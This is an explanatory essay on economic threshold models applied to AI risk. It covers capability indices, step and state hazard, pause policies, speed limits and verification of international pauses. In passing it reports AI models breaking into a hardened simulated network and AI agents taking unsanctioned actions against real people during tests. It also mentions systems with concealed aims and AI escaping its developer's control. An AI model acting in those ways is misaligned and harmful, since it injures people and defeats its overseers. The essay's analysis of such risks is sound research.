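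Each point on the index may not bring a disaster closer by the same amount, because the index measures performance on tests, even though its steady rise resembles a water table sinking at constant speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* also uses three other measures. One is the time horizon calculated by the evaluation group METR, which is roughly the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon because it grows by multiplication.

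The choice between these scales affects the estimated risk, as it did with temperature and carbon dioxide. Suppose that every ten index points correspond to a tenfold increase in task length, and that the threshold must lie within the next twenty points. A planner who spreads probability evenly over the index would estimate a 50 percent chance that the threshold lies in the first ten points, while one who spreads it evenly over task length would estimate 9 percent.

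The readings are also imprecise. Claude Fable 5, which held the record in June 2026, scored 162.5, with a 90 percent interval from 159.3 to 165.8. That interval is wider than most gaps between successive records. Some of the error is probably shared by all models and so wouldn't change their order, but a planner can't be quite sure what the record level is.

Computing power is another candidate for the stock. A developer chooses it before training begins, and a regulator could check it. However, better methods extract more capability from the same computing power, so a safe record at one amount doesn't show that next year's model trained with that amount will be safe. Capability is more closely tied to the danger, but developers can measure it only after they have trained the model. Epoch AI's trend line stood at 168 for mid-November 2026, and the 90 percent prediction interval for a new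 record model ran from 164 to 174. A developer therefore can't set a model's capability in advance the way an aquifer manager decides how deep to pump.

Deployment, meaning how widely people use AI and what they use it for, is a separate quantity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that in safety-critical fields, use lags decades behind invention. Which quantity to watch depends on the disaster. A system could escape its developer's control before it had any customers, but a collapse caused by everyone relying on the same faulty system requires wide use.

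### The size of the steps

Between September 2024 and June 2026, the record on the index rose in twelve steps that were small on this broad scale. The largest was 6 points, and ten were under 3 points, which is less than three months of progress at the usual pace.

AI capability at a single skill can jump from one model to the next. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes three OpenAI models trying to break into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every attempt. Its successors, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 such runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra, with median costs per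 run of $429 and $168. The institute had spent five months on the network, and its chief executive wrote that they had expected it to hold for a lot longer. On Epoch AI's trend, the record gains only about five points in the four months between GPT-5.6 Sol's release in July and the test of GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had disabled the models' safeguards against misuse, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The missing safeguards, at least, can't explain the gap between the models, because all three ran without them.

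A jump from never to always can still exaggerate the underlying change. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of a broader set of 226 hacking challenges of varying difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 86. That is a large improvement, but not a jump from never to always. Breaking into a whole network requires many steps to succeed in sequence, so small differences in reliability at each step can greatly change the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If an attack has 32 independent steps, it works 3 percent of the time when each step has a 90 percent chance of success, and 72 percent of the time when each has a 99 percent chance.

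Progress was gradual on an earlier, easier 32-step network. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6. Still, a catastrophe that required a long chain of successes might come more suddenly than a broad index would suggest.

Large steps matter because they may prevent a planner from stopping at the chosen level. In the worked example with a stopping level of 60, a planner at a safe 55 gains by moving to 60. If the only choice is between a next model that adds 10 units and no new model, the gain disappears, because the five units beyond 60 lose as much as the first five gain. If the model adds more than 10, the planner should stay at 55. Uncertainty about the size of the step also favors staying. When the next model might add anything from 0 to 20 units,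 the average is still 10, but the planner should stay at 55 because the large overshoots lose more than the small steps gain.

### Standing still

In an unknown-threshold model, a level of the stock that has done no harm so far will do none later. That may be true of some dangers from AI. For example, if the worry is that a more capable model could evade its developer's controls, and the present model cannot, then keeping the present model for another year adds little danger.

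The risk of misuse accumulates even when a model's capability stays the same, because people can keep trying to get harmful help from a deployed model and its safeguards sometimes fail. OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of requests designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks. Danger that accumulates over time at a given capability level is called *state hazard*. Unknown-threshold models contain only *step hazard*, which is danger that accumulates with each unit of capability gained.

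With state hazard, a planner can learn by waiting. As in Gerlagh and Liski's climate model, each year without a catastrophe lowers the probability that the hazard is high. This inference holds only while conditions stay the same, and they rarely do around a deployed model, since attackers also get more practised.

A model can also become more capable after its training stops. Better software around it can let it use tools, check its own work or run for longer, and so accomplish more. The stock then drifts upwards even if developers keep a promise not to train bigger models.

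Copying also prevents a full retreat. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or someone steals them, nobody can recall every copy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, planners could stop training new models but couldn't fully retreat from old ones. This matters because retreat is the planner's main way to limit the damage when a disaster may already be under way.

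### A threshold that moves

The capability level at which AI becomes catastrophic depends on how well developers control their systems and how well everyone else can withstand failures, and both change. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but also better at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of trick requests, while Sol refused 59 percent of the same set. These are a company's figures about its own product, and they concern a capability level already reached, so they can't show that the same methods will work at higher levels. They do suggest that the threshold can rise. Kapoor and colleagues want a broad set of defences that includes more than making the models trustworthy, and they call society's resilience the most neglected part.

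The threshold can also fall. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a survey of the dangers, describes people coming to depend on AI for thinking they used to do themselves, and companies deploying systems before adequate testing because rivals are close behind. Either would narrow the margin between capability and the threshold, even if capability stayed the same.

The risk then depends on how fast capability gains on the threshold. Suppose each point gained on the threshold carries a 0.5 percent risk. If capability rises 14 points a year and the threshold stays fixed, the risk is about 7 percent a year. If safety work also raises the threshold by 10 points a year, the risk is about 2 percent. If capability stops rising but growing dependence on AI lowers the threshold by 2 points a year, the risk is still about 1 percent a year.

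The result that speed doesn't affect the chance of crossing the threshold also no longer holds if the threshold moves. If the threshold rises by 5 points a year, a climb of 28 points closes the gap by 18 points when it takes two years but only 8 when it takes four, so the slower climb carries less than half the risk. This assumes that safety work continues at the same rate during the slower climb, which isn't certain because some of that work requires studying the newer models.

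### One threshold, several or none

The best-known reason to expect a critical point is AI that automates AI research. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. An initial gain then grows to twice its size if r is 0.5, or ten times its size if r is 0.9, and stops there. If r is 1 or more, the growth continues until something else, such as a shortage of chips, limits it. A gradual rise in r can therefore cause a sudden change in behaviour. Grey and Segerie warn that this kind of self-improvement could outpace people's ability to understand or control the systems.

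People disagree about how close r is to 1. METR has estimated that AI's help is already speeding up progress at Anthropic. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously, but they see a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and its progress on open-ended tasks. In one of their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote. Beyond r = 1, the stock would rise faster than anyone planned. That would not in itself be a disaster, but a planner who can no longer stop will reach whatever thresholds lie ahead.

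Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models critical points using catastrophe theory, the mathematics of sudden jumps. The model works like a ball resting in a hollow on ground that slowly tilts. The hollow becomes shallower until it vanishes, and the ball rolls far away. The ball's position represents the state of an AI system, such as how misaligned it is, and the tilt represents a control parameter. Losses are zero until the parameter passes a critical value.

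Perrier takes this critical value as given and lets the parameter fluctuate at random, which is the reverse of an unknown-threshold model. The danger is that when the parameter is near the known value, bad luck, such as an unusually strong wave of attacks, could push it across. If new fluctuations occur every month, keeping the parameter at the same average level is not safe.

Perrier's central claim is that the chance of an extreme loss comes to match the chance of crossing the threshold. This is true if crossing immediately causes an enormous loss, since a 1 percent chance of crossing is then also a 1 percent chance of a loss that large. The theorem is less secure because it requires that the larger the loss, the smaller the overshoot needed to cause it, but in Perrier's own example the loss grows with the distance beyond the threshold. The analysis still offers a useful warning that where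 losses jump from nothing to enormous, there are no moderate losses to learn from. But Perrier leaves open whether the parameter is computing power, data, agency or the force of attacks, so the model describes what would happen at a critical point but doesn't show that AI has one.

Other writers doubt that the danger lies at any particular level of capability. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts decisive risk, such as a takeover by an uncontrollable system, with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some further shock causes a collapse. Grey and Segerie list harms that could accumulate, including concentration of power and growing difficulty in telling truth from fabrication. They stress that these harms can build up without any single AI system behaving badly.

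Accumulative risk may still involve a threshold, but in the amount of damage. Accumulated harm then corresponds to environmental stress in Crépin and Nævdal's model. Suppose the present use of AI adds 5 units of harm a year and society repairs a tenth of the existing damage each year. The damage then rises from zero towards 50 units. If collapse occurs at 40, it would come after about sixteen years, even with no change in capability. Preventing it would require repairing the damage faster or using AI differently.

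Kapoor and colleagues expect capability to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, AI may well speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), by Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, is more dismissive of a critical point and treats the idea of a sudden "Singularity" as a holdover from 1990s science fiction. If institutions do set the pace, deployment is a better choice of stock than capability, and it may rise slowly enough for people to correct mistakes along the way.

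This argument is more convincing for AI's benefits than for attacks. A drug company has to wait for regulators, but an attacker with a model that can break into a company for $168 does not. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of this point. One reason they want stronger defences is that they expect capable models to be widely available.

These positions could each be right about a different danger. Automated research, large cyberattacks and the decay of institutions have different mechanisms, so they probably have different thresholds, and some may have none. If so, a safe record with models that can break into a hardened network is poor evidence about the safety of models that can run a research programme. The dangers may also interact. Grey and Segerie note that misuse can corrupt a system's training and so make the system less trustworthy. Similarly, crossing one climate threshold can bring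 another closer.

### Noticing the crossing

Even finding out whether a model has reached a given level of capability can take a while. After early tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI could say only that it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the highest danger level for cyber skills in the company's own scheme. The AI Security Institute tested the model from 10 to 13 November 2026, before its release, but the public learned the result on 1 December, about two weeks after the release.

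Harm can go unnoticed too. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how staff investigated unusual data transfers and found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power supply would be obvious within minutes, but the theft of a model's weights or a system's concealed aims might stay hidden for years. For dangers like these, the legacy of the past is above zero, and the absence of observed harm can't establish that earlier steps were safe.

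| Assumption | Does it hold for AI capability? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| There is one measurable stock | Roughly | The index tracks broad progress, but equal steps on it may not bring equal danger |
| Steps are small | For broad capability, yes; for some skills, no | Most records rose by under 3 points, but success on one hard network went from never to always |
| Standing still is safe | Not for misuse or accumulating harm; perhaps for some other dangers | People can misuse, copy and improve existing models |
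| The threshold is fixed | No | Safety work and resilience can raise it, and dependence can lower it |
| There is a single threshold | Unknown | Different dangers may have different thresholds or none |
| People notice a crossing at once | Unknown; it depends on the disaster | An attack may be obvious, but theft or concealed aims may not be |

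## What do economic models say about how fast to raise AI capability?

In economic models, how fast to raise AI capability depends on how much of the danger comes from gaining capability (step hazard) and how much comes from time spent at a given level (state hazard). The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), and economists have since used it to study how fast technology should advance.

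Write g(Q) for the units of capability a lab gains per month at level Q, h(Q) for the state hazard per month and k(Q) for the step hazard per unit. The lab spends 1/g(Q) months on each unit, so the total hazard of a climb is

H = ∫ [ h(Q)/g(Q) + k(Q) ] dQ

and the chance of a catastrophe on the way is 1 − e^(−H). A lab that halves its speed doubles the first term and leaves the second unchanged. Suppose a climb of 28 points carries a state hazard of 2 percent a year and a step hazard of 0.5 percent a point. The chance of catastrophe is 16.5 percent if the climb takes two years and 19.7 percent if it takes four. Slowing down makes this climb safer only if people use the time to reduce the danger. If two extra years of safety work halved both hazards, the risk of the slower climb would fall to about 10 percent.

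For a single lab that never retreats, a step hazard (a risk incurred with each increase in capability) and an unknown threshold give the same odds of catastrophe. If the step hazard k(Q) equals the hazard that a prior over the threshold assigns to level Q, then the survival probability e^(−∫k dQ) is exactly the probability that the threshold has not yet been reached. The two models differ when someone reaches a level that has already been reached safely, since a fixed threshold implies no further risk there, but a step hazard that comes from each new training run still applies. This difference becomes important once several developers are raising capability.

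### When going faster is safer

The case for speed begins with a model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) that includes only state hazard, meaning that the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe depends only on the current level of technology. Catastrophe is certain at any speed if the danger never fades, but if it eventually fades as technology advances, a faster civilisation spends less time at the dangerous levels and is more likely to survive. Stopping at a dangerous level leaves the yearly risk in place. At a constant hazard of 1 percent a year, a civilisation has a 37 percent chance of lasting a century and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a thousand years.

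This argument for speed leads to the opposite conclusion from the unknown-threshold model, in which a planner who stops is safe forever. The two differ on whether staying at the present level carries a lasting danger of catastrophe. The argument for speed requires a continuing chance of permanent ruin at today's level and a higher level at which that chance is lower. People already misuse AI models, but that alone does not meet these conditions.

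Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect such a level. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. Risk may therefore rise and then fall as technology advances, even if every new technology is dangerous in itself. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar pattern economists proposed for pollution.

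The result also assumes that everything affecting the danger speeds up together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which it doesn't. The hazard at time t is A(t)/(1 + t)², where A is the level of technology and the denominator represents safety measures that improve on their own timetable. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard is 2 and the chance of survival is about 14 percent. If A grows as (1 + t) to the power 1.5, the total hazard is infinite and the chance of survival is zero. Faster AI progress may also speed up work on defences, but laws, inspections and new institutions probably have their own timetables.

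Step hazard weakens the case for speed but doesn't reverse it. If each risky experiment has the same chance of disaster whenever it happens, doing the experiments sooner doesn't change their total risk. But doing many at once may be more dangerous than spreading them out, perhaps because people have less time to react. The safest speed may then be finite, but it remains above zero as long as there is any state hazard, according to a passage from a newer version of the study quoted in the blog post *Strategy* (2026).

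For example, suppose the state hazard is 1 percent a year and the step hazard per point is 0.01 percent multiplied by the speed in points a year. At 10 points a year, each hazard adds 0.1 percent of risk per point, for a total of 0.2 percent. At 5 points a year, the total rises to 0.25 percent because the climb takes longer. At 20 points a year, it is also 0.25 percent because the steps are more dangerous. In the later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the least risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Their conclusion concerns technology as a whole, so it doesn't establish that AI capability should grow at its present rate.

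### Adding safety knowledge

In these calculations, delay helps only if something reduces the danger in the meantime. In the economist Li Gan's model (*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, 2026), a stock of safety knowledge does this. The model follows a lab through a takeoff period, from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work.

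At full speed, the lab gives 45 percent of its computing power to customers, 50 percent to capability research and 5 percent to safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does. Quadrupling the computing power used for capability research doubles the speed of progress. More capable models also speed up the research, so progress is slow at first and very fast at the end.

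Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces every later danger:

hazard per month = [ h(Q) + k(Q) · g ] · e^(−S)

The first term in the bracket is state hazard, and the second is step hazard per unit multiplied by the units gained per month. In Gan's main scenario, the two terms are equal throughout the full-speed climb. A month of safety research at the usual 5 percent share adds 0.086 to S, which reduces all later hazard by 8.3 percent. Extra computing power has diminishing returns, so if the lab devotes everything it has to safety, it learns only 2.74 times as fast.

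Gan then asks whether a regulator can meet two limits. The first caps the monthly hazard at about 1.6 percent for each of three companies, or 4.9 percent together. The second allows no level of capability to arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, reflecting the fear that a rival would otherwise catch up.

Keeping both promises requires a minimum amount of safety knowledge. With no safety research, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so the lab must halve it almost six times. This takes 17.2 months even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety research. The lab has 30 months, because the full-speed climb lasts 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more. That is enough if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, but if it is less than 57 percent as productive, no policy can keep both promises.

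### Learn first, then replay

Under Gan's proposed policy, *learn-then-replay*, the lab first stops capability research for a year and devotes all its computing power to safety. It then makes the same climb in capability that it would have made at full speed, but a year later. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so capability research that would have needed half the total needs only an eighth. In the most cautious version, the other seven eighths go to safety research until the climb ends, and customers get nothing for 30 months.

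Both promises hold under this version as long as safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as the scenario supposes. At exactly 69 percent, the *productivity bound*, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The full-speed figure assumes the main scenario's higher productivity, so a comparison at equal productivity would favour the policy even more. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all of the value in the first two.

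A regulator with better evidence about safety research could choose a cheaper policy.

| Version of learn-then-replay | Lowest productivity at which both promises hold | Service value lost over five years | Catastrophe risk at the scenario's productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of learning, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% | 13% | 2% |
| 7.5 months of learning, then 40% of computing power on safety | 100% | 4.1% | 8% |
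| 12 months of learning, then the usual 5% on safety | 108% | 4.7% | 9% |

Gan cites a 1996 paper by Tsur and Zemel as an earlier model in which the chance of catastrophe depends on a stock that the planner controls, but does not use their unknown threshold. The regulator in Gan's model knows how dangerous every level of capability would be without safety research, so a year without catastrophe provides no new information about the danger. The regulator does not know how productive safety research is, and must commit to a policy before finding out. Holding capability at a level that looks harmless still carries risk, because state hazard continues, though safety research reduces it.

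The numbers come from judgements, mostly from a worked example by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The group put the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent over an 18-month takeoff, and at 40 percent if outside assessors capped each company's risk. Gan treats the second case as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The result, 8.3 percent a month, is therefore derived from the group's judgement and is not a measurement of safety research.

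Other forecasters are less pessimistic. Gan notes that the group Samotsvety Forecasting gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and that surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 percent for comparable outcomes. Lowering the full-speed risk doesn't change the required productivity, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion. The loss from caution depends much more on the assumed length of the takeoff. If the takeoff lasts 36 months at full speed, the most cautious policy gives up 43 percent of five-year service value instead of 13 percent. All these figures depend on the assumption that the danger ends when the takeoff does.

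The ceiling alone still allows a high total risk. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77 percent. Learn-then-replay is far less risky because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the very end.

### When to pause

Safety knowledge gives a month of waiting a value, which it lacks in the basic unknown-threshold model. Suppose the lab pauses and later resumes exactly the path it would have followed. The hazard it saves by pausing for one more month is roughly

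m · A − w

where m is the knowledge gained in the month, A is all the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of operating the current model for that month. At the start of the takeoff, with safety research at its usual level, m · A is about 0.119 and w is only 0.002. By month 16 the difference is negative, because the current model is already dangerous and little of the climb remains for new knowledge to protect.

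An early pause could still be a mistake if research on weak models is of little use for strong ones. Gan tests a case in which safety research becomes three times as productive by the end of the takeoff and half of the early knowledge becomes useless. A one-year pause then works best at month 9, when it lowers the risk from 75 to 27 percent. Pausing at the start lowers it to 30 percent, so pausing too early adds only 3 percentage points of risk in this case.

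If safety research achieves nothing, steadily slowing the climb to 30 months by limiting capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every dangerous level. A year's pause at the start instead lowers the chance by 4.7 points, because the first model is nearly harmless and the computing power that accumulates during the pause lets the lab pass through the later levels faster. This benefit would shrink or disappear if rapid steps were more dangerous than slow ones, as in the example with the two kinds of hazard. People who worry about a "compute overhang" expect such a dangerous rush after a pause.

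### Checking that a pause holds

If two countries agree to pause, each needs to know that the other has stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the takeoff model to a leader and a follower six months behind. The follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, so if the leader halts, the follower's progress slows as it draws closer. In Gan's example, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

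Suppose both countries pause and the follower then resumes in secret. Gan assumes that cheating is worth 3.2 to a country if it succeeds and 1.0 if the other side discovers it in time and restarts, while keeping the agreement is worth 2.5. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than keeping the agreement if the chance of timely discovery is at least 32 percent. A 32 percent chance would deter a country that compares expected payoffs, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

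The time available for discovery shrinks during the pause because computing power keeps growing. The follower could catch up with the frozen leader in 8.6 months after one year of the pause, and in 5.7 months after two. Inspectors have to work faster to keep the chance of discovery at 32 percent, which makes monitoring more expensive. A race is worth 1.0 to each country, so neither will spend more than 1.5 on monitoring to avoid one. With the costs in Gan's example, monitoring exceeds that limit after 18.9 months.

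Halving the cost of monitoring extends the limit to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If each country also verifies that the other is doing as much safety research as it is, the limit is 25.5 months. All these limits are much shorter than the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project has proposed for the United States and China. Gan says that the values the countries place on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the limits are only illustrations. The mechanism is more believable, and it suggests that an agreement would last longer if it limited the growth of computing power as well as its use.

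### Learning by using and learning by waiting

Gan's regulator learns nothing about the danger as time passes. Other economists make learning about the danger the main reason to choose one speed over another. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, models AI adoption with learning by waiting, in which knowledge of the harms arrives with time. *How Learning about Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), by Joshua Gans, instead models learning by doing, in which that knowledge comes from use.

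The advice can reverse depending on whether society can learn about harm by waiting or only by using the technology. Suppose a new use of AI brings society a benefit of 1 a year if it is harmless and a loss of 3 a year if it is harmful, and the chance that it is harmful is 30 percent. Its expected value is then −0.2 a year. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is harmful, society should wait. If only use can reveal this, the advice depends on whether people can withdraw the technology afterwards. If they can, a one-year trial is well worth making, because an expected loss of 0.2 in the first year leads to an expected gain of 0.7 in every later year. If they can't, the trial is a mistake, because the expected loss continues every year.

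Learning by doing works worst when the threshold for catastrophe is unknown, because the first sign of danger is the disaster itself. The argument for adopting AI quickly to discover its harms is therefore much stronger for harms such as biased hiring software than for a loss of control over AI.

### Why a cap on speed gives the best guarantee

In *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), the economists Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo model a technology that is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. A firm can raise the level of the technology but never lower it. People may learn more about which it is each time the level rises, and also as time passes.

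A firm may know more than its regulator. It is also more willing to take risks than society is, because it keeps an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or how much risk it is willing to take, so the regulator looks for the rule whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

The best rule is an *adaptive speed limit*. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself and had only public information, then caps the firm at that path's level in each period. The firm may stay below the cap without penalty, and the cap changes as public information arrives.

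No rule can guarantee a better outcome than the path the regulator would have chosen, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The remaining step is to show that a better-informed firm can't make the outcome worse under the cap.

Suppose the next level would bring society 1 if the technology is good and −1 if it is bad, and public information suggests a 60 percent chance that it is good. The regulator allows the step because its expected value is 0.2. The firm would bear only half of any harm, so it is more willing than the regulator to take risks. If private news lowers the firm's estimate to 20 percent, it holds back, and society avoids an expected loss of 0.6. If the news lowers the estimate only to 40 percent, the firm goes ahead, although society now expects to lose 0.2. But the regulator would have gone ahead too, without the news. Any news bad enough to stop the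 firm would also have stopped the regulator, had it known. Averaged over everything the firm might learn, society therefore gets at least the 0.2 it would have had under direct control.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this holds over many periods, when the firm may also go slowly to wait for news. They also prove that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule that has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to rewrite it. A firm can exploit a rule that it expects the regulator to change, for example by holding back now to get better terms later.

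Their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), arrived at a different rule, which combines a fixed tax on risky research with a hard quota on experimentation. In that model, information comes only from experimenting, so the regulator needs to limit how far the firm goes but not when. The quota resembles the stopping level in an unknown-threshold model. If waiting yields no information and any disaster would be immediate, a planner should go straight to that level, so adding a speed limit to the quota would serve no purpose. In the new model, the limit has to change over time because new information may arrive during a pause.

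The cap is "robust" only in the sense that its guarantee holds whatever the firm learns and however willing it is to take risks. The cap's level still depends on the regulator's prior, and it will be too high if that prior gives too little weight to the bad case. The bad technology in the model also does harm in each period, whereas a permanent catastrophe would end the process. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be and who should decide.

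One extension of the model represents safety work by letting a bad technology become good over time, though more slowly when it operates on a larger scale. An adaptive speed limit is still the best rule in this version. Waiting now gives people time to reduce the harm, as well as bringing information.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also judge that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments now looks premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling has taught people a great deal. The learning from scaling is relevant to their model, but the absence of harm is a weaker reason, because a safe outcome is poor evidence that the risk was worth taking.

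### A wait before a model helps build the next one

Some developers now support limits on speed. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues that developers' choices determine how large the risk is, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. One of his proposals is that a company that has trained a much stronger model wait 60 to 90 days before letting it help build the next. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days.

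The proposal limits how often a new model can feed back into research. It is looser than Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit because it does not limit the size of each step. A company could respond by training fewer models with bigger gaps in capability between them, which would make it harder to stop at a chosen level.

Gould and Bostock added the proposed wait to the AI Futures Project's takeoff model. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI model already in service, which is only slightly weaker than the new one. Amodei had earlier written about the benefits of an extra year or two, and Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide that much time.

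A four-month delay could still be valuable. At the rate in Gan's scenario, 126 days of ordinary safety research before the dangerous part of the climb would remove about 30 percent of the later hazard, and 37 days would remove about 10 percent. But if safety research achieves little, the delay might do harm. Gan studies a similar rule that makes researchers use older models, with a 21-month lag. When safety research produces nothing, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 percentage points, because it slows progress most when the models are most capable and most dangerous to operate. Amodei's proposed wait is far shorter, so both the benefit and the harm would probably be smaller.

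The wait also gives testers time to find problems that were not visible at first. How much this helps depends on how long such problems take to appear. If the delay is memoryless, a 60-day wait would reveal 63 percent of them when the average delay is 60 days, and 15 percent when it is a year.

Outsiders are already trying to measure how fast AI research is speeding up, as in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Whether such a speed-up makes raising AI capability more dangerous depends partly on whether safety research speeds up too.

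Suppose AI's help doubles the speed at which a lab raises capability, while safety research continues at its old pace. The lab spends half as long at each dangerous level, but it has half as much time to build safety knowledge. In Gan's scenario, 18 months of ordinary safety research removes 79 percent of the hazard that would otherwise remain at the end, and nine months removes 54 percent. The final model would therefore be more than twice as dangerous if the lab moved at the faster speed. If AI doubles the speed of safety research too, this disadvantage disappears.

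## What happens when several actors approach the same threshold?

When several people share a stock, whoever raises it usually keeps the whole gain, as a lone planner would, but everyone shares the loss if disaster follows. The lone planner in the worked example gained 0.5 from each unit of stock, stood to lose an income worth 20, and stopped at 60. Suppose five people share that income equally, and any of them can raise the stock and keep the 0.5. Each stands to lose only 4, so each is willing to continue until the expected loss from another unit, 4/(100 − Q), equals 0.5, at Q = 92. Going from 60 to 92 carries an 80 percent risk of disaster, and each unit added makes the group worse off on average.

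Sharing a danger doesn't always lead to recklessness, though. People who already have a lot to lose may hold back for purely selfish reasons.

### When self-interest keeps everyone at the safe level

In *Threatening thresholds*, Diekert (2017) studies a freshwater reservoir with several identical users. The reservoir refills every year unless total use passes an unknown threshold, after which it is worthless. The stock here is the amount of water used per year. All the users have the same prior over the threshold and know that the highest total use so far is safe. Each takes an equal share of that amount and decides how much more to take.

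A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Diekert proves that if the safe level is valuable enough, staying there is a Nash equilibrium, because anyone who took more would put a good supply at risk. The users need no authority to keep them at that level. If the safe level is worth less, they raise their use once and, if no disaster follows, stay at the new level.

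That one increase is usually too large, because each user keeps the extra water but bears only part of the added risk. A safe step also shows everyone that a higher level is harmless, and the user who takes the step ignores this benefit to the others. This makes the increase smaller, but usually not by enough to offset the effects of keeping the water and sharing the risk.

Diekert solves an example with a uniform prior from 0 to 100, in which users value each year's water 20 percent less than the previous year's. A single owner with a safe record at 30 goes to 39, at a 13 percent risk of disaster. Ten users with the same record go to 92, at an 88 percent risk. Yet if their safe record were already at 64 or above, the same ten users would stay where they were, just as a single owner would. A group with less to lose can therefore end up using more water than a group that started with more.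 (The starting point matters here because the users enjoy one year of extra water even if taking it ruins the reservoir.)

Draining the reservoir at once is also always an equilibrium, because one user's restraint saves nothing if everyone else is about to drain it. In the example with ten users, someone who sees an even chance that all the others will take everything is still better off being cautious over a wide range of safe levels. The users could do even better by agreeing to take the step a single owner would take and threatening to drain the reservoir if anyone took more, but carrying out that threat would also hurt whoever made it.

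In Diekert's model, any exploration happens in the first period because, as for a single planner, smaller steps would only delay the gain. This holds only if users can go as far as they like at once and the damage is the same however far they overshoot. If something limits each step, they take the largest one available each period until they reach a level worth keeping. If a larger overshoot leaves much less to live on, a single owner may do better with several small steps. In Diekert's example, two rivals still take just one step unless they are extremely patient, because each ignores the extra damage to the other.

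Computing power and research ideas limit how much each new model can improve on the last, so AI developers explore in many steps even if they would prefer to take one.

### When only the one who crosses pays

The incentives change if crossing the threshold harms only the actor who crosses it. *A revision game of experimentation on a common threshold* (Chen, 2020) analyses players who can save money by lowering their own action, such as factories that cut maintenance without knowing how little is enough. A player who goes below the threshold suffers a costly breakdown and leaves the game, but the others carry on.

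Each player now has a reason to let someone else go first and learn from the result. Chen finds that players lower their actions gradually, and more slowly when there are more players. *Bandits in the lab* (Hoelzemann and Klein, 2021) reports similar free-riding in an experiment where subjects could learn from one another's trials. Some subjects, however, became "lonely pioneers" who experimented while the others waited.

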